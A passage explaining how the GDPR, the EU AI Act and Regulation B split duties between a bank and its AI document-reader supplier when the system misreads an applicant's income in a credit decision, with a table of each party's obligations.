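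The bank can also become the provider if it buys a general document reader that wasn't high-risk and changes its intended purpose to evaluating creditworthiness. It would then take on the provider's duties, which are much heavier than an ordinary user's. Being private doesn't exempt a company that evaluates benefit applications for a public agency from the high-risk category, because Annex III covers systems used on an authority's behalf.

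The table applies these rules to the misread income.

| Rule | The bank's duty | When the supplier has its own duty |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR accuracy | Correct the income | When it uses the data for its own purposes |
| GDPR Article 22 | Meet the conditions for an automated refusal | When it produces a score on which the bank strongly relies |
| EU AI Act | Use a high-risk system with proper oversight | When it provides a system intended for high-risk use |
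| Regulation B | Give the specific reasons for refusal | When it regularly takes part in credit decisions |

The bank still has duties to the applicant even if a contract requires the supplier to compensate the bank. To meet those duties, the bank needs the supplier to share the audit trail for each value and to notify the bank before changing the parser or model.
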